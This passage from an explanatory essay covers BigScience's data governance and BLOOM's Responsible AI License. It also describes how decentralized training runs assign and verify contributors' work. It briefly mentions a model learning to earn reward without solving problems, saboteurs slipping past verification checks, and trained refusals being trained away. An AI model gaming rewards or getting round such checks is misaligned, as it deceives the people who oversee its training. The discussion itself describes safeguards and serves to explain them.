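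Suppose a Kenyan newspaper wanted to contribute its archive. The newspaper would be a rights holder because it owns the copyright, and the people in its articles would also be rights holders if they had privacy rights over the information. As the data provider, the newspaper would bring the archive into the network and could set conditions, such as research use only.

A library in Nairobi could then act as the data host. It would store and prepare the archive, control access to it and handle requests to remove material. It could also refuse data or add its own conditions. The governance group wanted hosts to be near the providers because nearby hosts would usually share the providers' legal system and better understand their intentions. The group called both providers and hosts data custodians.

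A university team that wanted to train a model on the archive would be a data modeler. It would have to accept the conditions set by the newspaper and the library, and could not share the text. Each party in the chain had to pass on the restrictions it had received, which Jernite and colleagues call "flow-down".

Lawyers and rights advocates, whom the plan calls data helpers, would advise on local law and represent people affected by the technology. The umbrella body, the Data Stewardship Organization, would bring together representatives of all these groups. It would provide standard contracts and shared software, and help the members agree on common rules. It would not be a party to the contracts, so it would probably have little power to enforce them.

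Consent depended mainly on the provider. The newspaper could refuse to take part or agree with conditions, but nobody would necessarily ask a woman who appeared in one of its articles. She could object afterwards if the archive included private information about her without her explicit consent, and the library would have to remove it. The stewardship organization would help hosts decide which requests were legitimate under local law.

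Removal only works if there are no other copies, so modelers could not share the text, and a host could require them to fetch a fresh version after a certain time. But scientists need to repeat each other's experiments, which is difficult if the data keeps changing. BigScience hoped to reduce this problem by publishing standard descriptions of the data and giving researchers access for specific studies.

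Removing an article from a dataset doesn't remove its influence on a model already trained on it. BigScience's *Data Provider-Host Agreement*, a draft contract for the network, required both sides to stop using the data within 14 days of ending the agreement and then delete it, but it allowed completed models to stay in use. A newspaper that withdrew after BLOOM's release would therefore not have changed the model.

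The contract could have given providers some influence over future models. They could tick a box to require any model trained on their data to be openly released or to carry a Responsible AI License. They could also let the host decide whether a user's values were compatible with theirs. People whose writing reached ROOTS through Common Crawl did not have these options.

### What BigScience put into practice

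BigScience carried out only part of this plan. It asked some providers for explicit permission to use their data, including the Allen Institute for AI (a collection of academic papers) and the French newspaper *Le Monde* (its articles). It also kept the sources separate until the last stages of processing so that it could handle each one under its own terms. Piktus and colleagues list explicit agreements with data custodians among the parts of the plan that BigScience used for ROOTS.

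The contract that BigScience published is a blank form marked version 0.1, and no signed copies seem to be public, so it is unclear what anyone signed. The draft gives the host an "irrevocable, perpetual" licence but allows either side to end the agreement with 60 days' notice. It refers to a clause on governing law that it does not contain, which is a serious gap in a contract meant for many countries. It also sends disputes first to the "BigScience Community", which was not a legal entity and wound down most of its organized work in May 2022.

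The network of hosts never fully came into being. BigScience's early project website, *Data Governance*, asked hosts to serve data for at least a year and mentioned approaching possible partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam. It still listed access and removal requests as open questions. When BigScience wrote the slides titled *Information for Data Custodians* in early 2022, it already counted national libraries and internet archives among its providers but was looking for more custodians. That June, Jernite and colleagues were still building the organization.

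In practice, Hugging Face hosted the collection on its own platform, which was much closer to the centralized storage the governance group had criticized than to a network of regional hosts. This may well have been the only realistic option for such an informal project.

BigScience also made access looser than it had planned. It had promised in the slides that no individual would be able to download data directly from the governance network. It later released 223 of the 498 datasets, where the licence, privacy risks and agreements with custodians allowed it. Users must share contact details and agree to follow the project's ethical charter to open the files, a much lighter check than a signed contract. Researchers who need the full collection can apply for access.

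Anyone can examine the rest through the search tool, which shows passages of up to 128 words. The tool has to hide personal information in its results because BigScience removed this information from the copy of OSCAR it used for training but left it in the stored version.

People who find their own writing or private details can flag a passage and explain the problem. Piktus and colleagues intended these reports mainly for research on data governance and describe no removals, so someone who flagged a passage in 2023 had no assurance that anyone would delete it. They write that the governance structure operated only during the workshop, but that a future project relying on the same hosts and agreements could use the reports to honour removal requests.

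The stored datasets, access controls and published designs were the main things to survive the workshop. There was probably no stewardship organization to run the system in 2025 and 2026, since the original structure had ended by early 2023 and its replacement was still only a possibility.

### How the deadline affected the data

The groups should have worked on governance, sourcing and preparation in sequence, but the deadline for using Jean Zay forced them to work on all three in parallel. Akiki and colleagues write that the groups also could not rely much on earlier methods, because language models and their datasets had grown so quickly in the previous two years.

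The groups held their cataloguing events in late 2021. The governance group presented its finished design in June 2022, a few weeks before BLOOM's release, which was too late for the design to determine how BigScience collected the text.

The computing schedule's best-documented effect was on privacy. Laurençon and colleagues cite the schedule as one reason they used simpler rules for removing personal information. The organizers also say they failed to fully establish the international network because they had too little time before training.

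More time might have improved the catalogue as well. McMillan-Major and colleagues recommend that future projects recruit more people through partner organizations and allow more time for news of their events to spread. They also suggest dividing the work into smaller tasks and working with libraries and archives, which already describe collections professionally. This might have uncovered some of the missing licence information.

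Even with a later deadline, BigScience would have had no legal entity or money for licences. It would probably still have used some web crawl, and it would have had no practical way to contact millions of authors. Working in parallel also helped, because the governance group could adjust its ideas to the problems the other groups ran into.

Akiki and colleagues would have liked the groups to analyse the finished collection and use what they learned to improve the rules. The search tool made such analysis much easier, but Piktus and colleagues did not present it until February 2023, seven months after BLOOM came out.

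## The ethical charter and the Responsible AI License

While the data groups collected text, other BigScience participants wrote an ethical charter and a Responsible AI License (RAIL). The charter set out principles for the people building BLOOM, and the license set rules for everyone who used the model afterwards.

### Writing the charter

BigScience's ethical and legal scholarship group led the work on the charter. The group wanted an approach that people from many countries and professions could share without first agreeing on what each value meant. Jernite and colleagues explain that it found virtue ethics, utilitarianism and deontology (the ethics of duty) unsuitable because these traditions aim for a single definition of values. The group turned instead to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which people confront different views and balance them without making them identical. The group's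 reading of Western ethics is rather harsh. The British philosopher W. D. Ross, for instance, built a theory of duty around several principles with no fixed ranking.

The charter used the concept of harmony to support value pluralism. Participants could order its values differently, but they were not to treat any as less important. An engineer might think first of reproducibility, for example, and a lawyer of responsibility. This approach made it easier to agree on a text, but it offered no way to resolve conflicts between values, such as the one between openness and responsibility when BigScience had to decide how to release BLOOM.

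The group began by collecting ideas in a shared document. For several months it alternated between live meetings every two weeks and written discussion on Slack and in comments. Akiki and colleagues found this alternation important because defining values stirred up emotions. More participants joined in once there was a first draft to discuss. Experts in applied ethics and law made a final revision, and BigScience adopted the latest version through a questionnaire. The questionnaire reached collaborators who had no time for ethical debates, but it left less room for detailed objections. Akiki and colleagues do not report how many people answered it or agreed.

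### What the charter asked of participants

BigScience's ethical charter separates intrinsic values, which are held for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which help to achieve something else. The five intrinsic values are inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. BigScience pursued inclusivity by bringing academic disciplines together, diversity by making the model multilingual, reproducibility through transparency, and openness through accessibility, which meant making the work easy for outsiders to understand. It expected the intrinsic values to last, but could replace any of the extrinsic values if it found a better means.

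The charter made some fairly definite commitments. Participants promised to provide equal access to the results and to run experiments that other scientists could repeat. They would release the model openly, "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model". The charter's idea of responsibility covered the environment as well as society, so BigScience committed to developing tools to monitor and lower its energy use and carbon footprint. It also promised to explain its work to the public, especially to communities that had shared data.

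Members were accountable individually and as a group, but the charter named no penalty and no body to judge complaints. Members who disagreed with a value had the right to object "at appropriate times and places", but the charter did not specify what would happen next. Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stronger Together* that a company can punish an employee who breaks its code of ethics. BigScience's volunteers had no employer within the project. Pistilli and colleagues accept that a charter is hard to enforce by itself and argue that it should be paired with a more binding document, such as a licence.

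### From the charter to the licence

Pistilli and colleagues describe how accessibility, a value in the charter, shaped the licence. Accessibility was a means to openness, so the licence lets anyone copy, change and share BLOOM. Because wide access also made misuse easier, BigScience balanced it with responsibility by adding a list of forbidden uses. Participants also wrote a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails, and tried to make it understandable to non-specialists. While writing it, they identified unsuitable uses for BLOOM, and some of these went into the licence.

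BigScience first considered a non-commercial licence. According to Jernite and colleagues, participants dropped the idea because they could not define commercial use, and because the risk of harm often depended more on other features of a use. Free medical advice from a charity, for example, could be more dangerous than a spelling checker sold by a company. They instead forbade particular uses, which let businesses use BLOOM. This is one of the clearer cases of discussion within BigScience changing an outcome.

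The charter was only one source for the list of forbidden uses. Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues had already argued for licences that restrict use in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), and Contractor belonged to BigScience's model governance group. Responsible AI Licenses, a group that promotes such licences, reports in *From RAIL to Open RAIL* that it helped develop BLOOM's licence. Participants also drew on the European Union's draft AI Act. The restriction on exploiting a group's vulnerabilities closely follows Article 5 of the draft, and the one on justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum matches headings in the draft's list of high-risk systems.

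The licence's preamble cites the charter, which is direct evidence of a connection, but the licence drew on so many sources that it might have looked much the same without a charter. The fullest account of the connection comes from insiders, Pistilli and three co-authors, who all worked at Hugging Face and had taken part in BigScience.

### Whether the charter changed the data or the model

Akiki and colleagues write that BigScience's approach, grounded in the charter, "modulated all processes" in making BLOOM and ROOTS. They give no example of a data or modelling decision that changed because of it, and the examples in *Stronger Together* concern the licence and the documentation.

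The charter's effect is hard to isolate because the founders' application for computing time had already named similar values. Someone who argued for more African languages in late 2021 could have cited these values, but would probably have made the same argument without a charter.

BigScience missed one of the charter's most specific goals, which was to cover the 20 most spoken languages in the world. BLOOM's official list omits Russian, Japanese and German, which are usually all in the top 20. The charter did not override the rule that speakers had to do the work of adding a language, or stop BigScience from using OSCAR despite the conflict with consent and privacy. The charter mentions privacy only briefly, in a passage about legal guidance, and does not list consent among its values.

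That guidance came from a week-long event with BigScience and New York University in January 2022, where about 30 legal scholars answered participants' questions about the law in nine jurisdictions. They produced a handbook on copyright, licensing, privacy and other matters. The events for cataloguing data sources had already ended, but BigScience could still use the advice in planning the model's release.

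The charter may have indirectly affected the data. One of its examples of accessibility is translating calls for help finding sources. A translated call could have reached a speaker who suggested a website that ended up in ROOTS. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened.

### The terms of the licence

BigScience (2022) dated the licence 19 May, about two months before it released BLOOM. The licence is an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience". BigScience adapted it from the Apache licence, so much of it is standard open-source wording.

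Paragraph 2 gives users a free, worldwide and permanent right to copy, modify and share the model and the accompanying code. Paragraph 3 gives them similar patent rights, which they lose if they sue someone for patent infringement over the model. The licence does not cover the training data.

The license defines derivatives broadly, to include both fine-tuned versions of BLOOM and other models trained to behave like it, for example on text that BLOOM has generated. Offering a model over the internet counts as distributing it, even if customers never receive a copy.

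Under paragraph 4, anyone who distributes BLOOM or a derivative must include the use restrictions in an enforceable agreement with the recipients and tell them the restrictions apply. The distributor must also supply a copy of the licence, mark any changed files and keep the copyright notices. The distributor may add terms that are consistent with the restrictions. Paragraph 5 adds a duty to require all users to comply. Paragraph 6 makes users responsible for the text they generate, and BigScience claims no rights over that text.

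Attachment A contains the restrictions themselves. The full text appears in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, an entry in a catalogue of software licences. Users must not use BLOOM or a derivative:

1. to break any applicable law;
2. to exploit or harm minors;
3. to generate or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others;
4. to generate or spread personal information that someone could use to harm an individual;
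5. to generate or spread content without making clear that a machine wrote it;
6. to defame, disparage or harass others;
7. to impersonate others;
8. to make fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights or create or change a binding obligation;
9. to discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or personality, whether known or predicted;
10. to exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or mental characteristics, by distorting a member's behaviour in a way likely to cause harm;
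11. to discriminate against people because of legally protected characteristics;
12. to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
13. to generate information for the justice system, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as a prediction that someone will commit fraud.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compared seven licences with restrictions like these. Almost all covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. BLOOM's licence does not mention weapons, but the licence for Meta's language model Llama 2 forbids using the model to build them.

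Paragraph 7 contains the only specific remedy for misuse. BigScience reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model or change its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms would be hard to enforce against someone who had downloaded the weights and was running them on a private computer.

The licence has no general clause that ends a user's rights after a breach, and it grants copyright permission irrevocably. BigScience could still argue that the permission only covers people who follow the conditions, but BigScience was never a legal entity, so it is unclear who would make that argument in court. The licence defines the licensor to include anyone who may have rights in the model or who distributes it, so Hugging Face or individual participants might be able to enforce the licence. It does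 not specify a court or which country's law applies.

### An example of a forbidden use

Suppose a French software company fine-tunes BLOOM to draft replies to customers' letters and sells access to it online. The company may charge money, but it has to include the 13 restrictions in its contracts because the fine-tuned model is a derivative and the online service counts as distribution. The *BigScience RAIL Guide* from the Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom similarly tells developers to apply the same restrictions to a fine-tuned model, state the licence and preferably supply a model card.

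One customer, a private clinic, uses the service on its website to explain blood test results to patients. This breaks restriction 12, even if the explanations are accurate and a doctor checks them. The clinic has also broken its contract with the software company, which can close the clinic's account. That should be easy because the model runs on the company's servers.

If the company had left the restrictions out of the contract, it would have broken paragraph 4 itself, and the clinic could reasonably say it had never agreed to them. BigScience's participants could complain to the company. To sue, they would have to establish who owned rights in the model and which law applied, and they would struggle to show a financial loss because they had given BLOOM away.

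Enforcement would be harder still if the company had sold the clinic a copy of the weights. The company would have no account to close and might never learn about the website. A patient harmed by a wrong explanation probably couldn't rely on the licence, since she was not a party to it. She would have to use medical or consumer law, which would protect her whatever licence the model had.

### A rule about use and a change to the model

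A licence doesn't change the weights, so the model would explain the blood tests in every version of this example. To make it decline, developers would have to change the weights, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals. BigScience's fine-tuning for BLOOMZ taught the model to carry out tasks and presumably did little to make it refuse the 13 uses.

A trained refusal affects even people who have never read the licence, although anyone with the weights can try to train it away. A licence can take a user's purpose into account, which often can't be determined from a request. For example, restriction 3 applies only when someone intends to harm others. Even if both sent the model the same request, a teacher could generate false news stories for a class on propaganda, as long as they were labelled, but a man trying to ruin his neighbour could not.

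BigScience could have released an updated BLOOM that refused forbidden requests, and paragraph 7 would have required users to make reasonable efforts to adopt it. BigScience does not seem to have released such an update.

### The dispute over the licence

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licences that limit what people may use software for. BLOOM's licence has such limits, so it fails the definition, and ScanCode LicenseDB classifies it as "Proprietary Free". Volunteers examined BLOOM in 2024 as part of the Initiative's work on open-source AI. One commenter on the Initiative's *Report from BLOOM working group* called the model proprietary and asked why the group existed. The reply was that the group had examined systems whose makers called them open.

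In the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, under *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, BigScience accepted that openness and responsible use could conflict but thought a licence could serve both. McDuff and colleagues note a practical difficulty with RAIL restrictions. A developer whose project depends on GPL code may be unable to release it with them, because the GPL has its own requirements.

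The wording also causes problems for people who want to comply. When Yacine Jernite invited comments online in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher working on linguistic steganography objected to restriction 5. Linguistic steganography hides secret messages in ordinary-looking text so that censors don't notice them, and announcing that a machine wrote the text would defeat the purpose. A BigScience member promised to discuss the problem with others, but the restriction is still in version 1.0.

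Several other restrictions are just as broad. A harsh restaurant review might count as disparagement. A dissident who used BLOOM to write a pamphlet could violate restriction 1 if criticizing the government is a crime in their country. Restriction 12 has no exception for medical supervision, although McDuff and colleagues also record wording that allows medical advice under professional oversight.

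A copyright owner can usually enforce conditions on the use of a work, but *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) concludes that copyright probably does not protect a model's weights. Copyright requires a human author and does not cover purely functional things, and a training program computes the weights automatically. BigScience would then have to rely on contract law, which generally binds only people who have agreed to the contract. Someone who got the weights from a third party and never saw the licence might be free to ignore it.

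How courts would treat a breach could also vary by country. Pistilli and colleagues report that German courts have treated breaches of open-source licences as copyright infringement, while a claimant in France has to choose between copyright and contract. Those cases concerned ordinary software. There seems to be no public case of anyone enforcing the BLOOM licence, so its legal force remains untested.

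Defenders of such licences see uses for them beyond lawsuits. In 2020, Contractor and colleagues described them as "legally enforceable" and also hoped they would build norms of responsible behaviour alongside legislation. Pistilli and colleagues compare them to the GPL and MIT open-source licences. Most software developers know roughly what those two licences require and respect them. A company's lawyers might well reject a project that broke BLOOM's licence even if a lawsuit was unlikely, and an employee who objected to the project could point to the relevant restriction. Hugging Face could cite the licence when removing a derivative from its site.

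Restrictions may also persuade developers to share models they would otherwise keep private. McDuff and colleagues, several of whom helped create RAIL licences, interviewed four researchers who had used such licences. One described wanting to release work openly but worrying about what people would do with it. This argument is weaker for BLOOM because BigScience had planned an open release from the start.

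### How widely developers use and pass on the restrictions

RAIL licences spread quickly after BLOOM's release. A general version of BLOOM's licence came out in August 2022 for other kinds of models, with no major changes, according to Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. BigCode, one of BigScience's successors, later wrote its own. McDuff and colleagues counted 209 models with a RAIL licence on Hugging Face in September 2022 and 41,700 in January 2024, when they made up 24 per cent of all models with a licence. Much of the growth came from image generators, after the popular Stable Diffusion adopted use restrictions. RAIL licences ranked only fourth by downloads.

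Their share has since fallen. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) puts it at 12.1 per cent, against 61.5 per cent for open-source licences. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 19 per cent of licensed models in April 2025 had licences from a wider category, which includes companies' own AI licences, such as Llama's. These studies may not have counted the same licences, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

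*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), however, reports that licences without use restrictions were losing share of downloads, mainly to licences with acceptable use policies. Use restrictions have therefore remained common among popular models even as RAIL's share has shrunk. Companies such as Meta write many of these policies themselves, without discussions like those BigScience held.

Most people who build on a restricted model do not pass on its restrictions, as they would be expected to if licences established norms. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application on GitHub. Where the licences were known, AI-specific terms survived only 4.2 per cent of the steps from model to application. In about 78 per cent of those steps, the application had a permissive licence such as MIT or Apache. Of the 321 such applications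 built on BigCode's model StarCoder, 314 had dropped its terms. The 2025 study, which used a different sample, found that only 0.4 per cent of applications kept AI-specific terms.

These figures describe licence labels, so they do not show that anyone used a model in a forbidden way. An application whose own code is labelled MIT can also obey every restriction. But licences like BLOOM's require developers to pass on the terms, and for the 2025 study Jewitt and colleagues also searched the applications' licence and notice files. Most developers had probably overlooked or ignored the requirement. Jewitt and colleagues add that the licences provide no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, and that ordinary compliance software was not built to check them.

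### The licences of the decentralized models

The companies behind the decentralized runs chose licences without restrictions on use. Covenant AI released Covenant-72B under Apache 2.0, and Prime Intellect did the same with INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2. Nous Research appears to have released Consilience under the CC0 public domain dedication, with the MIT licence as an alternative.

| Model | Licence | Forbidden uses | Duties when sharing a modified version |
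|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience RAIL 1.0 | 13 | Pass on the restrictions, include the licence, mark changes, keep notices |
| Covenant-72B | Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, mark changes, keep notices |
| INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 | Apache 2.0 | None | Include the licence, mark changes, keep notices |
| Consilience | CC0 or MIT | None | None under CC0; keep the notice under MIT |

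The clinic could have used Covenant-72B to explain blood tests without breaking the model's licence, though it would still have had to follow medical law. The French software company could have added BLOOM's 13 restrictions to its own version of Covenant-72B, because the Apache licence lets people set further terms for their modifications, but it could not have removed those restrictions from a version of BLOOM.

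A permissive licence is also easier to follow. A developer using Covenant-72B does not have to decide whether a harsh review counts as disparagement, or write a contract that passes 13 restrictions on to every customer.

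## What a compute contributor does in a decentralized run

A person who lends a computer to a decentralized run installs the coordinator's software and keeps the machine connected. The software does almost everything else. In INTELLECT-2, contributors' machines only ran the model, while in Covenant-72B each machine trained a complete copy of that run's model and sent back the changes.

### Writing answers for INTELLECT-2

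When the owner of the four RTX 3090s registered her machine, Prime Intellect's worker program uploaded a description of it to a central directory. A program called the orchestrator searched the directory for new machines and sent each one a signed invitation. For security, this kept the orchestrator's address hidden from machines that had not yet joined. Jaghouar and colleagues call the run permissionless, so the orchestrator probably invited any suitable machine without needing approval from anyone at the company.

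Her machine then downloaded the current 62-gigabyte model from one of several relay servers. Sending a new version to all the contributors took 14 minutes on average. The machine calculated a checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and compared it with the one from the training cluster. If the two differed, it discarded the file and tried the next version. Contributors' machines had no direct contact with each other. Prime Intellect decided against letting them share the model, partly because this would have revealed contributors' internet addresses.

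Next, the machine asked a central counter which training step still needed answers. The formula that assigned its problems set the starting number, or seed, of a random number generator:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far for this step}$$

The same seed always produces the same choices. Real addresses are very long, but if hers had been 1,234, her first seed at step 50 would have been 1,234 × 50 + 0, or 61,700, and after one submission it would have been 61,701. Anyone who repeated the calculation could see which problems her machine should have answered. She could not skip a problem she thought was pointless or ask for more geometry.

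At each step the run collected 16 answers, or rollouts, to each of 256 problems. Contributors' machines also tested the programs the model wrote by running them in a protected environment. A correct mathematical answer or a program that passed all its tests earned one point, and anything else earned nothing. Prime Intellect gave no partial credit for passing some of the tests, because the model might have learned to earn points without solving the problem.

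The score also depended on length. Each prompt told the model how many tokens to spend on thinking, and the total reward was

$$r = r_{\text{task}} - 0.0003 \times |\,l_{\text{target}} - l\,|,$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is the point for a correct answer, $l_{\text{target}}$ is the requested length and $l$ is the actual length. If the prompt asked for 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 5,000 tokens scored 0.7. A correct answer of 8,000 tokens scored −0.2, which is worse than a wrong answer of exactly the right length. Prime Intellect had decided how much a user's time was worth compared with a correct answer. The runs were too short for the model to learn to keep to the limit.

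The training cluster compared the answers to each problem. If they all earned the same score, the comparison was useless, so the system kept collecting answers until it had a full batch of useful ones. Contributors' machines kept working while the cluster trained, so their answers came from a version of the model at least two steps old. Jaghouar and colleagues had tested delays of up to four steps on a much smaller model and found no loss in performance.

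The machines that generated answers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the training cluster, or just over 80 per cent of the total, but only the cluster changed the model's weights. The acknowledgements list 18 contributors, mostly by username, and two of the usernames appear to belong to members of the Prime Intellect team. Eight of the 18 names also appear in the acknowledgements for INTELLECT-1.

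### How Prime Intellect checked the answers

Prime Intellect did not know most of these contributors, so it checked every submission using validators, which were programs on machines it trusted. The validators mainly used a method called TOPLOC. While a contributor's machine wrote an answer, it recorded a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens. A validator could then run the finished answer through its own copy of the model and check whether the fingerprints matched. A model can process a finished text much faster than it can write one, so the check was up to 100 times faster than writing the answer. The check also tolerated small differences in arithmetic between types of graphics card.

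Other checks covered how the model had picked its words, whether an answer had ended normally, and whether the reported scores were within the permitted range. The validators repeated the seed calculation to confirm that the machine had answered the right problems. To save time, they tested only a random sample of the submitted data, usually within a minute.

If a file failed the check, the system rejected it and penalized and expelled the machine that had sent it, whatever the owner's motive. An owner who replaced the assigned algebra with questions about medical ethics because she thought the model needed them would have failed the same check as someone trying to avoid work.

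### Training a copy of Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B contributors, called peers, needed far more expensive hardware but had no more freedom. They registered on Subnet 3, the part of the Bittensor network that hosted the run, and downloaded the model. Covenant AI had already converted the training text into tokens and stored it online in pieces. The system assigned each peer a set of these pieces, which could overlap with other peers' sets, and the peer's software downloaded them in advance.

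Each round gave his machines 20 minutes to train. They took 30 training steps, which covered about 12 million tokens, and ended up with a slightly different model from the one they had started with. The software then calculated the pseudo-gradient, which is the difference between the two:

$$\Delta_i = \theta - \theta_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the shared weights at the start of the round and $\theta_i$ for contributor *i*'s weights at the end. The model has almost 73 billion weights, so sending every difference over an ordinary internet connection would have taken far too long. The software sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096 and rounded them heavily. It saved what it left out and added most of it to the next round's update. Lidin and colleagues report that this made the updates more than 146 times smaller, and that peers spent only 70 seconds per round on average exchanging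 them.

He uploaded the result to online storage, where a validator running software called Gauntlet could score it. The main score measured whether the update helped the model predict text. If $L(\theta; B)$ is the model's prediction error, or loss, on a small batch of text *B*, the score is

$$s_i(B) = L(\theta; B) - L(\theta^{+i}; B),$$

where $\theta^{+i}$ is the model after the validator applies contributor *i*'s update. A positive score means that the update reduced the error.

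Gauntlet calculated this score on a sample of each peer's assigned data and on random text from outside it, to find peers who had ignored their assigned data. Training on a passage usually improves a model's predictions of that passage more than of others. An update that lowered the loss by 0.05 on the assigned text and 0.03 on the other text would therefore look normal, while the reverse would suggest that the peer had trained on something else or copied someone else's work.

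Testing every peer this way in every round would have taken too much computing, so Gauntlet tested some of them each time and kept a running ranking. It also ran quicker checks on every peer, such as whether its model matched the shared one. It then chose at most 20 updates to include.

The software also adjusted the size of the updates before combining them. An update ten times as large as the others would otherwise have had about ten times as much effect on the average. Gauntlet scaled each one relative to the median size, which a single extreme update can hardly change. Every peer then downloaded the chosen updates and calculated the same new model:

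$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} \hat{\Delta}_i$$

$R$ is the number of updates included, $\hat{\Delta}_i$ is a compressed and scaled update, and $\alpha$ sets how far the model moves. Covenant AI kept $\alpha$ at 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 when progress stalled near the end. This run had no central training cluster like Prime Intellect's, but Covenant AI still made decisions like these, and the peers' software carried them out.

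### The whitelisted runs

INTELLECT-1 used an earlier version of the same approach in October and November 2024. Each machine trained for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then the machines averaged their changes to the model. The run started with four machines, each with eight H100 GPUs, and had up to 14 machines at once, connected through a private network. Prime Intellect approved the contributors, so the run had less need for a system like Gauntlet. The safeguards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe deal mainly with machines that crashed or left. When four of 12 machines disappeared together, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

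Nous Research also approved the contributors to Consilience and asked anyone interested to email it. Psyche's coordinator contract supplied a random seed that determined which training text to use. Each contributor's software fetched its share of the text, trained on it and sent compressed results to the others. The contract picked some machines as witnesses to confirm that the rest were doing their work. Contributors could join or leave between blocks of training steps without disrupting the run.

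Psyche did not yet have a reliable way to detect wrong results. Nous Research planned to give two machines the same text and compare their results, but even machines that do the work correctly produce slightly different results, and it was still studying how much difference to allow. It called practical verification an open problem, and the lack of it was presumably one reason for the whitelist. Nous Research had promised in an earlier announcement to move to a permissionless network over time.

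### Why one honest contributor can replace another

All these rules make contributors interchangeable, and a short argument shows why. Suppose *R* contributors start a round with the same weights $\theta$. Contributor *i* receives a random sample of text, $X_i$, and her machine applies the coordinator's training procedure, *A*, which produces new weights $A(\theta, X_i)$. Her update is

$$\Delta_i = \theta - A(\theta, X_i).$$

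The argument needs four assumptions:

- All contributors start from the same weights.
- The system draws each sample from the same distribution, *D*, whoever receives it.
- Everyone uses the same procedure, with the same objective.
- Everyone honestly reports the result.

Each update is then the same function applied to a random draw from the same distribution. All the updates therefore have the same expected value:

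$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i \mid \theta] = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}[\theta - A(\theta, X)] = \mu(\theta)$$

The contributor's number, *i*, does not appear on the right side of the equation. If contributor *k* replaces contributor *j*, the average update changes by $(\Delta_k - \Delta_j)/R$, which has an expected value of zero. The replacement adds noise but does not push the model in any particular direction.

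Swapping one contributor for another also adds fairly little noise. If the samples are independent and a typical weight's update has standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of *R* updates has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{R}$. A swap changes that average by an amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma/R$, which is $\sqrt{2/R}$ times the random variation the run had anyway. For the 17 updates in a typical Covenant-72B round, that ratio is about 0.34.

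Each round starts from the result of the one before, so small differences add up, and two runs with different contributors would end with different weights. But if the choice of contributors doesn't affect the range of possible results in any round, it doesn't affect the range for the whole run either. Changing the contributors is like retraining the model with the texts in a different order.

The argument also applies to INTELLECT-2 if $X_i$ stands for the problems that the seed selects and the procedure is writing and scoring answers. Two workers with different addresses would get different problems from the same pool, but they would use the same model and scoring rule.

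The result is even stronger under the test of influence, because the assignment rules fix a contributor's sample whatever she believes. If she had held different views, her machine would have returned the same update, apart from tiny rounding differences. She can still refuse to take part, but that decides only whether she supplies computing power, not what the model learns from it.

The engineers were sensible to want this, because a coordinator can accept strangers' machines only if it doesn't have to worry about who owns them. Covenant AI could open its run to anyone with the right hardware because Gauntlet left peers so little to decide. If the company had let each peer choose the training text, it would have needed a way to judge those choices, and would probably have brought back the whitelist.

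### Where the assumptions fail

None of the four assumptions holds perfectly in practice, but most of the exceptions give contributors no influence because they depend on the machines or on the coordinator's software.

The samples, for example, may differ more than the argument allows. If one peer's data is mostly football reports and another's is mostly legal documents, their updates will differ for a reason other than chance. Jaghouar and colleagues noticed that some of the datasets for INTELLECT-1 kept related texts together, so they shuffled the data before training. Even without the shuffling, the system would have decided which peer received which texts.

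A machine's history can also affect its update. In Covenant-72B, the software saved the changes it had not sent and added most of them to later updates, so a new peer would send something slightly different from an established one. In INTELLECT-2, machines with slower connections received new weights later. When selecting updates, Gauntlet favoured those that most reduced the loss on Covenant AI's data, which probably made the run follow the company's choices more closely.

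Data that contributors hold themselves would be a real exception. Psyche's software lets participants run their own data servers and keep their data private. If contributor *i* trained on a different distribution whose expected update was $\mu_i(\theta)$, the expected average would move by

$$\frac{\mu_i(\theta) - \mu(\theta)}{R}.$$

Contributors to the Consilience run don't seem to have had a say in the training data. Nous had already chosen the three collections, and a contributor who stored the data locally was supposed to have a copy of the same text. They would have had a say if they had supplied their own data. For example, if a Tanzanian publisher joined a run of 17 contributors and trained on its archive of Swahili novels, the novels would account for one seventeenth of each update, and withholding them would change the model in a predictable direction.

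The assumption of honesty depends on imperfect checks. INTELLECT-2's validators tested samples, Gauntlet tested only some peers in each round, and Psyche had no finished system for checking contributions. A dishonest contributor who got past the checks might be able to manipulate the model, but this would be sabotage, not a form of participation that any of the projects offered. Nous wrote that only experiments could show how far someone might steer a run this way.

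### Who chose the content

The coordinators chose what the models learned from, mostly by combining collections that other people had already filtered.

| Run | Training content | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | FineWeb-Edu (55%), The Stack v1 (20%), FineWeb (10%), DCLM (10%), OpenWebMath (5%) | Prime Intellect, with tools from Arcee AI |
| INTELLECT-2 | 259,000 mathematics problems and 26,000 programming tasks | The run was itself post-training of QwQ-32B |
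| Consilience | FineWeb, part of FineWeb-2, The Stack v2 | None in the first run |
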